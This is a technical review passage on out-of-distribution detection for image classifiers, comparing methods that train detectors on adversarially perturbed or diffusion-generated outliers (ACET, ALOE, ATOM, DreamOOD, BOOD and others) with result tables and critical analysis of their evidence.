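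In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) judge a perturbed image by whether the model still classifies it correctly. If it does, the image should pass, and if it doesn't, the image should rank as more uncertain. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't ensure this, and in their comparison several recent versions made networks harder to fool but worse at ranking their mistakes as uncertain. The rule is sensible for a classifier that may abstain, but it makes being "outside" the data depend on the model's errors, so a better classifier would have a different boundary around the same data.

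Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, put the two rules in separate networks, a classifier and a verifier. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to assign perturbed images their true labels. The system rejects an image when the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer. For example, if the classifier labels the noisy cat image "dog" and the verifier assigns "dog" a probability of 5%, the system rejects the image. The image probably passes if the classifier still labels it "cat".

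This removes the contradiction, but the system still depends on the attacks used in training. When the attacker targeted both networks at once on CIFAR-10, 57% of the adversarial images got through with the type of perturbation the verifier had trained on, and 96% got through with an L2 attack it had not trained on. The verifier also doesn't learn where the data ends, because it trains only on images whose correct label is one of the known classes. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs and its verifier could both label a horse "dog", and the system would accept the image.

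## Training detectors on outliers pushed towards the data

DROCC starts from real data and searches outward. The search can also start from something clearly outside the data, such as noise or a photograph from an unrelated collection, and change it until the detector is likely to accept it. Training then teaches the detector to reject the result. This mostly avoids the dispute over altered cats, because a slightly altered photograph of a mailbox still shows a mailbox, which a detector for cats and dogs should reject.

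As in DROCC, the search follows the detector's score, so it finds inputs that the detector wrongly accepts, whereas an attack on a classifier finds inputs near the boundary between two classes. These wrongly accepted inputs may be far from the data, because the score can also peak where there is no data.

### Two rounds in one dimension

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from −6 to 6, the data consists of −1, 0 and 1, and the detector stores a separate score for each number. It accepts any number that scores above 0.5. Two outliers start at 3 and 6. In each round, an outlier moves to a neighbouring number if that number has a higher score, and training then sets the score at the outlier's position to 0.1.

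| Input | −5 | 1 (data) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| After round one | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| After round two | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In round one, the outlier at 3 moves to 2 and the outlier at 6 moves to 5. The detector wrongly accepted both numbers, and training corrects this. In round two, the outliers start from 3 and 6 again. The first moves to 4, which the detector also wrongly accepts, and the second stays at 6 because 5 no longer scores higher. After this round, the detector rejects everything to the right of the data.

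Training on 3 and 6 without a search would have achieved nothing, because the detector already rejected them.

The detector still accepts −5 because no outlier started near it. If the outliers could move two places per round, the one at 3 would end at 1, and training would teach the detector to reject real data. The result depends on where the outliers start and how far they can move.

### Starting from noise

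Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks can be highly confident far from the data, proposed a remedy called adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). The classifier's confidence serves as the detector's score, and the weights minimise

average loss on training images + λ · average over noise images z of [ max log(confidence at u) ]

where the maximum runs over all images u that differ from z by at most 0.3 in any pixel. Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half were uniformly random. Hein and colleagues blurred both kinds to give them some larger-scale structure. They also trained a version on the same noise without the search. These are the AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

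| Input to reject | Ordinary training | Noise, no search | Noise with search (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise after an attack | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| LSUN classrooms | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 after an attack | 3.4% | 1.4% | 51.2% |

Trained on noise without the search, the network rejected plain noise perfectly, but an attack on the noise still made it confident. The search almost completely fixed this, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. It did very little to improve detection of unfamiliar photographs. Nearly all of the gain on SVHN came from training on plain noise, and detection of CIFAR-100 and LSUN didn't improve. Hein and colleagues saw no resemblance between the perturbed noise and real images, so the search was correcting mistakes around noise, not in the region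 between familiar and unfamiliar objects.

The search helped more when the training data was SVHN, raising the AUROC from 96.0% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.4% to 99.7% on LSUN.

The last row of the table is more surprising, because ACET never trained on attacked photographs. Its average confidence on them fell from 100% to 63.3%. But its AUROC was 51.2%, which is close to chance, so the drop was not enough for a working detector.

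### Starting from photographs

Photographs of other things start out closer to the training data than noise does. In *outlier exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), a classifier also trains on a large, unrelated collection of photographs and learns to give every class equal probability on them. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) showed that the resulting detector is very fragile. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255, in both the CIFAR-10 test images and the OOD images, raised its FPR95 from 4.47% to 99.99%.

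Their method, ALOE, perturbs both kinds of image during training. The weights minimise

average over training images of [ max loss for the true label ] + λ · average over outliers of [ max loss for equal probabilities ]

where each maximum runs over changes of at most 1/255 per pixel and λ is 0.5. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, after the removal of images that also appear in CIFAR. These are the results for CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets:

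| Training | FPR95, clean | FPR95, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.67% | 99.98% |
| Perturbed training images, no outliers | 66.99% | 98.44% |
| Outlier exposure | 4.47% | 99.99% |
| Outlier exposure with perturbed training images | 10.46% | 88.91% |
| ALOE | 5.47% | 53.99% |

The last two rows differ only in the search from the outliers, which improved both results. The search made up for most of the harm that perturbing the training images had done to clean detection, leaving ALOE slightly worse than plain outlier exposure on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the search made clean detection worse still. The clean FPR95 was 56.49% for outlier exposure, 60.00% with perturbed training images and 61.99% for ALOE. ALOE also did poorly against larger attacks, with an FPR95 of 82.53% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255.

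Chen and colleagues also tested images altered by 1/255 to fool a classifier instead of the detector. The ALOE detector rejected 8.85% of the altered CIFAR-10 images, at a threshold that rejected 5% of clean ones. They conclude that such images are closer to the training distribution than to OOD data. That may be right for such small changes, but a low rejection rate is weak evidence for it, because ALOE trains the network to be confident on perturbed training images, and even ordinary networks are often more confident on attacked images than on clean ones.

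### Choosing outliers that are already close

A large collection of photographs contains some that a detector nearly accepts without any perturbation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, argue that most of the others are too easy to teach the detector much. Their classifier has an extra class for outliers, and each pass of training goes as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 random images from 80 Million Tiny Images.
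2. Sort them by the probability that the current network gives to the extra class, so that the hardest outliers come first.
3. Skip a fraction q of the list and keep the next 100,000 images.
4. Train on these and the ordinary training data. For half of each batch, first perturb the outliers with PGD to make the network accept them.

The loss on the outliers is again a maximum over small perturbations, this time of the loss for the extra class. Chen and colleagues also tested the selection and the search separately. These are the FPR95s averaged over six OOD datasets:

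| Outliers | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with search | 2.65% | 44.31% | 51.50% | 70.33% |
| Hard, no search | 1.87% | 99.90% | 36.94% | 99.97% |
| Hard, with search (ATOM) | 1.69% | 20.55% | 32.30% | 38.72% |

The search is essential against attacks, but selection matters more for ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-100, adding selection to the search lowered the clean FPR95 by 19.2 percentage points, while adding the search to selection lowered it by 4.6. On CIFAR-10, the search lowered it by only 0.18 points. The search helped somewhat against corrupted images, which none of these networks had trained on. When the test used whichever of 75 corrupted copies of each OOD image the detector scored as most in-distribution, the search reduced the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 30.58% to 25.26%.

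Skipping the hardest outliers can improve a detector. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, ATOM's clean FPR95 was 44.38% when it skipped none (q = 0), 26.91% with q = 0.125 and 38.56% with q = 0.75. Chen and colleagues explain that the web collection contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images, which rank among the hardest outliers although a detector should accept them. As in the one-dimensional example, an outlier too close to the data can itself be data. The collection contains little that resembles SVHN, and with SVHN as the training data, q = 0 gave the best result, 0.07%.

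They also proved that nearby outliers can reduce the amount of data a detector needs. In their model, the data is a spherical Gaussian in d dimensions, and the detector accepts inputs that fall inside a ball. Finding the right ball takes roughly d/γ² data points without outliers and d/γ⁴ with them, where γ measures the gap between the data and OOD inputs. For d = 10,000 and γ = 3.16, outliers reduce the number of data points needed from about 1,000 to about 100, ignoring constants.

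The proof assumes that the outliers surround the data, which adversarial examples for a classifier generally don't. The number of outliers it needs also grows exponentially with γ⁴ and is more than 10⁴³ in this example, although far fewer are enough if they are spread perfectly evenly.

### Energy functions from adversarial training

An *energy function* gives each input a number that should be low on the data and high elsewhere. Yin, Li and Rohde (2022), in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, argue that the reverse search produces one. They train a network D to output the probability that an input is data rather than an outlier. Training maximises

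average over data of log D(x) + average over outliers of [ min log(1 − D(x′)) ]

where x′ is any point the search can reach from the outlier. D is a sigmoid applied to the network's raw output f, and the energy is −f. The argument has four steps:

1. Let α be the highest value that D takes anywhere. A perfect search with no distance limit moves every outlier to a point where D = α.
2. The second term is then log(1 − α), and the first can be at most log α.
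3. The sum log α + log(1 − α) is largest when α = ½.
4. To reach this maximum, D must equal ½ at every data point and be at most ½ everywhere else.

No input outside the data then has lower energy than the data. Yin and colleagues point out that D captures the support of the data but not its density, since it has the same value at common and rare data points.

However, "at most ½" allows D to be ½ everywhere. A network that outputs ½ for every input reaches the same maximum but can't detect anything, so the proposition doesn't guarantee that D is lower outside the data. Yin and colleagues rely on the training process to lower it there. An untrained network has many peaks outside the data, and the search finds them so that training can lower them, as in the one-dimensional example. In their two-dimensional demonstration, the plotted values of D after training ranged only from 0.4972 to 0.4984.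 A detector can still rank inputs by such small differences, but slight errors in D could change the ranking.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) studies training without a search. It shows that when a classifier is trained to have high energy on a set of outliers, the ideal result is equivalent to a classifier that separates the data from those outliers. The energy therefore depends on the choice of outliers as well as on the data.

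#### Where the outliers start

Yin and colleagues tested how the outliers' starting points affect training, using a cluster of data in the middle of a square. When the outliers started all over the square, training removed the peaks outside the data. When they all started in the lower left corner, some peaks remained because the search never reached them.

On CIFAR-10 they compared three collections of starting images, and the most varied, 80 Million Tiny Images, gave the best results. But they judged this by the realism of the generated images, not by OOD detection. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to ImageNet and found that training can also start from pure noise, although starting from photographs led to better generated images. It too states that the method models the support and not the density.

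Energy models that use other kinds of search have a similar weakness. In *Mitigating Out-of-Distribution Data Density Overestimation in Energy-Based Models*, Kim and Ye (2022) found that training with short random searches often gives OOD data a high density. Their remedy spreads a set of points evenly over the region where the model assigns high density. This improved OOD detection on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

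#### How far the outliers move

The proposition assumes an unlimited search, but the CIFAR-10 detector in the paper trained with a limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean length of each change to an outlier. Spread over 3,072 pixel values, that is less than 0.01 per value, so each outlier stayed very close to the photograph it started from. The detector's results therefore can't confirm the proposition. They resemble ALOE's, with a large gain under attack and none on most clean photographs:

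| OOD data | Outlier exposure, clean | Outlier exposure, attacked | Yin and colleagues, clean | Yin and colleagues, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 99.4% | 0.6% | 93.0% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.4% | 2.7% | 88.3% | 70.3% |
| ImageNet | 89.8% | 1.5% | 89.7% | 71.2% |

(The figures are AUROCs.)

For larger images, Yin and colleagues trained without a distance limit. On photographs of faces, the search could move an outlier up to 40 steps of length 2, a total distance of 80. The resulting detector separated faces from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 99.9%, even when an attack changed the ImageNet photographs by a distance of 7. When the attack could change them by 100, the AUROC fell to 4.1%.

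An AUROC of 4.1% means that these heavily altered photographs scored higher than real faces in about 96% of pairings. The trained network was therefore still far from the ideal solution, at which no input scores higher than the data. Some of the photographs may have come to look like faces, since the same kind of search generates realistic faces from ImageNet photographs, but at the ideal solution even those would not score higher than real faces.

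The search can also fail because the detector has become too good at telling the data from unmodified outliers. When Yin and colleagues first trained D on faces, it soon separated them perfectly from the other photographs, apparently by a few low-level features. The search then moved the outliers very little, and they never came to resemble faces. Penalizing steep changes in D around the data solved the problem.

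### Generated outliers pushed by a single step

The methods above need either noise or a large collection of unrelated photographs. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, instead trained a generator on the CIFAR training images and used about 10,000 unlikely outputs as outliers. They then moved each outlier by one step of the FGSM type, with the classifier's energy in place of the loss:

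x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ energy), where energy = −log Σ exp(f_k)

Here f_k is the classifier's score for class k. The detector is more likely to accept an image with lower energy. Training drives the network towards giving the moved image equal probabilities for all classes.

On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the average AUROC over eight unaltered OOD datasets rose with ε, levelled off, and then fell slightly. Adding random noise to the same outliers also helped somewhat, but the gradient step consistently helped more, especially on CIFAR-100. These results are some of the better evidence that pushing outliers towards acceptance can improve ordinary OOD detection. However, the test sets included plain noise and "fooling images", meaningless pictures that networks classify confidently, so some of the gain may come from these rather than from photographs of unfamiliar things. Accuracy on clean images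 hardly changed, falling from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100.

The moved outliers had energy closer to that of real CIFAR images but didn't look like them. As with Hein and colleagues' noise, the search seems to have found inputs that the detector scored wrongly. Botschen and colleagues also found that perturbing the training images significantly worsened performance, which agrees with the clean results in Chen and colleagues' ALOE experiments.

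Inputs made to fool a classifier may be less useful for training a detector of this kind. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) observes that they typically have high energy, and that adversarial training moves them back to the low energies of clean images. An energy-based detector already tends to reject high-energy inputs, whereas the reverse search looks for outliers whose energy is too low.

### Searching a generator for accepted outliers

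Most of these attacks test a detector on small pixel changes, the same kind of change it trained on. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, searched through larger and more natural changes. In one version, they rotated, shifted, scaled and sheared OOD images. In another, they trained the generator StyleGAN2 on an OOD dataset and searched its 64-number latent code for the image that the detector was most inclined to accept. They ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps each and kept the most acceptable image from each. These are the AUROCs for detectors trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the OOD data:

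| Detector | Test images | Pixel attack | Rotation, shift, scale and shear | Generator search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 62.0% |
| ACET | 96.6% | 90.5% | 75.3% | 42.5% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 61.6% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 89.3% |

The last column compares ordinary CIFAR-10 images with the worst outliers the search found. The first column is a better guide to how often a detector accepts a typical house number. The comparison in the last column relies on the assumption that everything the generator produces is still an outlier, which is reasonable for a generator trained only on house numbers.

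ATOM's training made it far more resistant to pixel attacks than outlier exposure, but the two did equally badly under the generator search. With faces as the OOD data, ATOM did slightly better, at 77.1% against 73.6% for outlier exposure. CSI, which learns from transformed copies of the training images rather than collected outliers, did best on house numbers but reached only 48.4% on faces.

A search limited to small pixel changes covers only a small region around each training outlier. A house number with a different shape or colour can lie well outside all these regions, much as −5 was out of reach in the one-dimensional example. In a separate run of 1,000 searches, the generated house number that ATOM rated most typical ranked above about 8,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

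## Making outliers by perturbing learned features

Small pixel changes rarely alter what an image shows, so some methods instead perturb a network's internal features, the numbers that a late layer computes from the image. These features depend mostly on the image's content, and changing them can change that content. Unseen classes differ from the training data in content. The main method below also has only 768 features to perturb, compared with 150,528 pixel values in a typical ImageNet photograph.

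The drawback of altering features is that nobody can look at 768 numbers and judge whether they describe something unfamiliar. Two earlier methods, VOS and NPOS, trained detectors directly on altered features despite this. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) instead turned altered features back into images.

### How a feature becomes an image

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In Stable Diffusion, the model that Du and colleagues used, a text encoder turns a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a jellyfish" into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which steer the noise removal. Their method, DreamOOD, replaces the embedding of the word "jellyfish" with a feature vector.

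This works only if image features and word embeddings share the same space, so DreamOOD first trains an image encoder to match them. For a photograph of class y with feature vector z, scaled to length 1, the loss is

−log [ exp(T(y)·z / t) / Σ exp(T(j)·z / t) ]

where T(j) is the embedding of the name of class j, the sum runs over all classes, and the temperature t sets how strongly small differences count. The loss falls as z turns towards the name of its own class and away from the others. The encoder also serves as a classifier, which picks the class name that best matches z.

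DreamOOD then selects training features that are far from their neighbours, adds random noise to them, and keeps the noisy versions that are furthest from the training features. It searches for regions where data is sparse, without using the decision boundary. As Du and colleagues increased the noise, the decoded pictures of jellyfish and ladybirds gradually turned into other things.

NPOS chooses features in much the same way as DreamOOD but doesn't decode them, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what decoding adds. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the average FPR95 was 46.68% for NPOS and 40.31% for DreamOOD. But NPOS did better on house numbers from SVHN, with an FPR95 of 11.14% compared with 58.75% for DreamOOD.

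### Pushing features across the decision boundary

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, kept this way of decoding but used an attack on the classifier to choose and move the features:

1. Train the encoder and compute the feature vector of every training image.
2. Attack each vector with steps of the FGSM type, z ← z + 0.015 · sign(∇loss), until the predicted class changes or 100 steps have passed. Count the steps.
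3. Keep the 5% of vectors that needed the fewest steps.
4. Push each of these across the decision boundary with the same kind of step, then take two more steps.
5. Put the result in place of the class name in the prompt, and let Stable Diffusion draw it. This produces 1,000 images per class, or 100,000 in all.
6. Train a new classifier on the labelled photographs, with an added loss that teaches it to separate photographs from generated images by their energy.

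CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so step 3 leaves 2,500 vectors. The diffusion model must generate about 40 images from each vector on average, varying only the starting noise.

The perturbations are much larger than the step size of 0.015, because each step changes all 768 numbers by that amount and so moves the vector a Euclidean distance of 0.015 × √768, or about 0.42. If the attack starts from vectors of length 1, as the encoder's formula implies, a vector that crosses the boundary on its first step and then takes two more can move by up to 1.25, more than its original length. The number of steps is therefore a coarse measure of distance, and "just past the boundary" only loosely describes where the outliers end up.

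These are the FPR95s for DreamOOD and BOOD. ImageNet-100 is a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

| Training data | OOD data | DreamOOD | BOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | 58.75% | 5.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 (scenes) | 70.85% | 40.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 24.25% | 2.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN (scenes) | 1.10% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 46.60% | 5.10% |
| **CIFAR-100** | **Average** | **40.31%** | **10.67%** |
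| ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist (plants) | 24.10% | 18.33% |
| ImageNet-100 | Places (scenes) | 39.87% | 33.33% |
| ImageNet-100 | SUN (scenes) | 36.88% | 37.92% |
| ImageNet-100 | Textures | 53.99% | 51.88% |
| **ImageNet-100** | **Average** | **38.76%** | **35.37%** |

The improvement on CIFAR-100 is very large, but on ImageNet-100 it is only 3.4 percentage points, and BOOD did slightly worse on SUN.

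The CIFAR-100 comparison isn't a clean test of the attack either. The DreamOOD figures are the ones that Du and colleagues published, and the two encoders differ, since DreamOOD's used a temperature of 0.1 and BOOD's used 1. Part of the gap could come from the encoder. (Such borrowing is common. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026), which proposes a newer outlier generator, also repeats published figures for methods without official code.)

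### Is the decision boundary the edge of the data?

Liao and colleagues also trained detectors on features chosen or moved in other ways. These are the averages for CIFAR-100:

| Outliers decoded from | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Features nearest the decision boundary, not moved | 99.61% | 7.83% |
| Randomly chosen features, pushed across | 44.26% | 89.79% |
| Features moved away from the centre of their class | 40.51% | 91.63% |
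| Features with random noise added | 18.99% | 95.04% |
| Features nearest the decision boundary, pushed across (BOOD) | 10.67% | 97.42% |

The first row is the clearest evidence in these experiments that the decision boundary differs from the support boundary. Its outliers came from training images that the classifier labelled correctly but could easily be made to mislabel. Such images may be hard to classify, but they are in-distribution, and so are faithful pictures of what they show. In about 92% of pairings, the detector scored an out-of-distribution photograph as more familiar than a real CIFAR-100 photograph, presumably because it had learned to reject pictures of the CIFAR-100 classes.

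Randomly chosen features also ended up just past the decision boundary, but they made much poorer outliers than BOOD's. If the decision boundary were the edge of the data, the starting point shouldn't matter this much. The random version even did slightly worse than DreamOOD, which ignores the decision boundary. Liao and colleagues explain that features near the boundary are more sensitive to perturbation. Features from deep inside a class may also need many of these large steps, and so end up with values that the diffusion model can't turn into a sensible picture.

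Random noise did surprisingly well, accounting for 21 of the 30 percentage points between DreamOOD and BOOD even though it has no preferred direction. Liao and colleagues don't state whether the noisy features also came from the nearest 5%, but they present this as a comparison of ways to perturb, which suggests that the features did. If so, the choice of features mattered more than the direction in which they were perturbed.

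Moving features away from the centre of their class also takes them out of the cluster, but the resulting detector was no better than DreamOOD. One possible reason is that a picture of a jellyfish with extreme features still shows a jellyfish.

#### Two steps further

Liao and colleagues tried taking zero to five extra steps after the predicted class changed, and found that two worked best. They warn that too few steps may leave the feature too close to the data, while too many may make it in-distribution again.

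This can happen on the number line from the first section, where the cats end at −0.2 and the dogs begin at 0.2. If the classifier switches from cat to dog at 0 and each step has length 0.06, a cat at −0.2 crosses the boundary on its fourth step, which takes it to 0.04. Two more steps take it to 0.16, still in the gap between the cats and the dogs. A seventh step takes it to 0.22, among the dogs.

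Moving directly outward from a support boundary leads further from the data, at least at first. But a decision boundary has data on both sides, so moving away from it in either direction eventually leads to a class. The best number of extra steps therefore depends on the width of the gap between the classes, which varies from pair to pair. If the cat and dog data met at the boundary, even the first step across would produce a dog.

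Gaps between classes are still a sensible place to look for outliers, since an unseen class can sit there. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) found that features of familiar images tend to lie further from decision boundaries than features of unfamiliar ones, and based a detector on this. For a feature vector h with predicted class m, it computes the distance to the boundary with each other class k,

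|(w_m − w_k)·h + b_m − b_k| / ‖w_m − w_k‖

where w and b are the weights and biases of the last layer. It averages these distances and, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes, divides by the distance from h to the average training feature. Without that division, an input could score as more familiar just by being far out. On the number line, the point 5 is further from the decision boundary than any dog is, although it is well outside the data. BOOD, like other attacks that push inputs towards another class, produces no outliers out there.

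Du and colleagues found that even an embedding midway between two classes may decode into a familiar image. When they mixed the embeddings of two class names, the decoded images tended to show ordinary members of the training classes. Some must still have been useful outliers, because the best mixture, half of each name, gave an FPR95 of 43.36% on CIFAR-100, only three percentage points worse than DreamOOD.

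### What the diffusion model already knows

Stable Diffusion learned from about five billion captioned images collected from the web. These must include many house numbers, rooms and plants, so a detector trained on images it generates benefits indirectly from far more data than CIFAR-100. DROCC, by contrast, makes its outliers from the training data alone.

In *GOOD*, Gao, Liu and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and a classifier on only five. When they steered the diffusion model away from images that the classifier scored as likely, its images moved away from those five classes and towards the ones the classifier had not seen. The classifier's scores determined which images to avoid, but the diffusion model could generate the unseen classes because it had trained on them.

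This confound matters most when comparing BOOD with detectors that use no outliers. DreamOOD decodes with the same version of Stable Diffusion and also generates 100,000 images, so outside knowledge alone can't explain the difference between BOOD and DreamOOD. Knowledge of other classes also isn't enough by itself. For ImageNet-100, Du and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of the 900 remaining ImageNet classes and used the generated images as outliers. The average AUROC was 87.84%, lower than both DreamOOD (92.02%) and an energy-based detector that used no outliers (89.46%).

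BOOD may do worse on data very different from its diffusion model's training data, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. On ImageNet-100, BOOD accepted 51.88% of the texture images as in-distribution at the FPR95 threshold, while NPOS, which never decodes its features into images, accepted only 8.98%. Gao and colleagues attribute this weakness of image-generating methods to Stable Diffusion's training data, which makes it hard for the model to generate images with features similar to those of the texture images.

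Decoding can also turn a feature that has barely crossed the decision boundary into an image well inside the training distribution or far outside it. Gao and colleagues observe that a small change to an embedding can change the picture greatly and unpredictably, or leave it indistinguishable from the training data. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that existing methods often produce outliers far from the data.

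A cleaner test of BOOD would use a diffusion model trained only on the detector's training data. The model's images would probably be less varied, but any improvement would have to come from that data and the search.

### Easy and hard test sets

Most of the test sets in the BOOD table are far-OOD. House numbers and surface textures look very different from the animals and objects in CIFAR-100, so a detector can reject them even if its boundary around those classes is imprecise. Liao and colleagues also tested two near-OOD collections, with ImageNet-100 as the training data. On NINCO, the FPR95 fell from 57.08% for DreamOOD to 54.37% for BOOD, and on SSB-Hard it fell from 77.29% to 75.48%. The BOOD detector still accepted an average of 64.93% of these near-OOD images as in-distribution.

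These small gains are evidence against the strongest reading of BOOD's results, because a method that located the edge of the data should help most with inputs just past it. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) calls near-OOD detection the more critical challenge and argues that the standard benchmarks overlook it. It also warns that outliers made in feature space may overlap with normal data when the features don't separate the two well.

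Image size may explain part of the contrast between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, while Stable Diffusion normally generates images at 512 by 512, so its outliers must be shrunk a lot. Gao and colleagues found that their own method worked better with less shrinking. Its average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 25.66% with a 512-pixel diffusion model and 19.50% with a 128-pixel one. A detector could also learn to recognise traces of the shrinking instead of unfamiliar content, but Liao and colleagues didn't test for this.

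### Following a detector's score instead

An attack can also use a score for how familiar an input is as its guide, without waiting for the class to change. At each step as the diffusion model generates an image, Gao and colleagues nudge the image towards higher energy or towards features further from those of the training images. On ImageNet-100, their average FPR95 was 17.68%, half of BOOD's 35.37%, with 23,000 generated images instead of 100,000.

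Much of that lead comes from how they score test images. Their detector combines energy with distance in feature space and sets the balance by comparing the whole test set with familiar images. BOOD's detector doesn't use that information. With energy alone, their FPR95 was 30.82%, which is still better than BOOD's, so good outliers don't have to cross a decision boundary.

#### SynOOD

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a training photograph and tries to remove its subject. For a photograph of a panda, a language model that can process images lists the other things in the picture, such as bamboo, leaves and a railing. A diffusion model then partly redraws the photograph using those words as the prompt. The method computes the energy of the result with an image classifier and uses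 the energy's gradient to adjust the diffusion model's starting noise. Three rounds of this produce an image with a similar setting but a different subject, such as flowers in place of lipsticks in one example.

The direction of these adjustments is unclear. Li and colleagues describe them as gradually replacing the panda, but the loss they print falls as the energy falls, so reducing the loss would make an energy-based detector more likely to accept the image. If the formula is right, the method resembles the searches in the previous section, which push outliers towards acceptance.

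They used the images to fine-tune a CLIP-based detector that compares each photograph with the names of the ImageNet classes and with thousands of words for other things. The average FPR95 fell from 25.40% to 14.27%. Fine-tuning on images that a diffusion model generated directly from the words for other things lowered it only to 21.93%. This suggests that staying close to real photographs helps, but the two sets of images differ in more than the use of the gradient, so we can't tell how much the search contributed.

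On a separate benchmark, the gain was again mostly on easier inputs. FPR95 fell from 25.73% to 17.11% for far-OOD images and from 74.74% to 71.68% for near-OOD images.

#### Boundary aware learning

An earlier method does without both images and outside data. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, trained a generator to imitate the features of real images and a discriminator D to recognise real ones. D also trained on two kinds of outlier. "Trivial" outliers are random points in the smallest box that contains a batch of real features. "Hard" outliers start as imitations f of real features and take one FGSM-type step that lowers D's score:

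f′ = f − ε · sign(∂D/∂f)

This step attacks the detector D, whereas BOOD attacks the classifier. Unlike DROCC, which searches for points that the detector wrongly accepts, it moves towards points that D already scores lower. The outliers are hard only in that they start close to the data.

With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the method reduced the FPR95 of an ordinary classifier from 79.7% to 17.3% on SVHN and from 81.2% to 18.7% on LSUN. DreamOOD, using the same type of network, had an FPR95 of 58.75% on SVHN and 24.25% on LSUN. The training details differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that large gains on far-OOD images don't require what a diffusion model has learned about the world.

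It is harder to determine how much the attack contributed. With CIFAR-10 as training data and TinyImageNet as OOD data, a discriminator trained only against the generator already reduced the FPR95 from 41.1% to 17.9%. Adding outliers reduced it further to 8.1%, but Pei and colleagues added the trivial and hard ones together, so the random points in the box may account for most of that further reduction.

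## Comparisons with other sources of outliers

Most of the detectors described so far differ in more than their outliers, so it is hard to say how much the adversarial search contributed. In February 2026, Mondal and colleagues made a fairer comparison. For each of five detectors, they kept the detector and network the same and changed only the outliers. Adversarial inputs worked better than pure noise on average, but usually worse than photographs of classes held out of training.

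### One detector, three tuning sets

The five detectors work on an already trained network. ReAct caps the activations in the last hidden layer, ASH keeps only the strongest activations, and KNN measures the distance to the k-th nearest training image in feature space. Each has one number to set. VRA has three, because it removes weak activations, shifts middling ones and caps strong ones. PLF passes each activation through a curve made of three straight pieces, which takes seven numbers. All except KNN then use the energy of the result as the score.

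Mondal and colleagues set these numbers with three kinds of outlier:

- Images of pure noise, with each pixel value drawn at random around mid-grey.
- FGSM copies of in-distribution images, with ε at 0.005, 0.01 or 0.1.
- Photographs from held-out classes. They removed some classes at random, trained a new network on the rest, and tuned the detector to tell the removed classes from the others. They averaged over many random choices and then used the resulting settings with the original network.

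The held-out method is much more expensive. For CIFAR-10 alone it took 50 extra networks, whereas FGSM needs none.

They tested the tuned detectors on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, using five combinations of network and training data. That gives 27 results for each detector and outlier source. The table shows the average AUROC, with the number of test sets on which each source was best in brackets:

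| Detector | Numbers to set | Noise | FGSM images | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 84.1% (9) | 84.5% (5) | 85.2% (13) |
| ASH | 1 | 82.6% (7) | 83.8% (16) | 83.4% (4) |
| KNN | 1 | 81.2% (2) | 83.3% (7) | 83.3% (15) |
| VRA | 3 | 78.0% (6) | 83.9% (4) | 85.1% (17) |
| PLF | 7 | 79.7% (3) | 82.1% (2) | 84.9% (22) |

(For KNN, noise and FGSM images tied for best on three test sets.)

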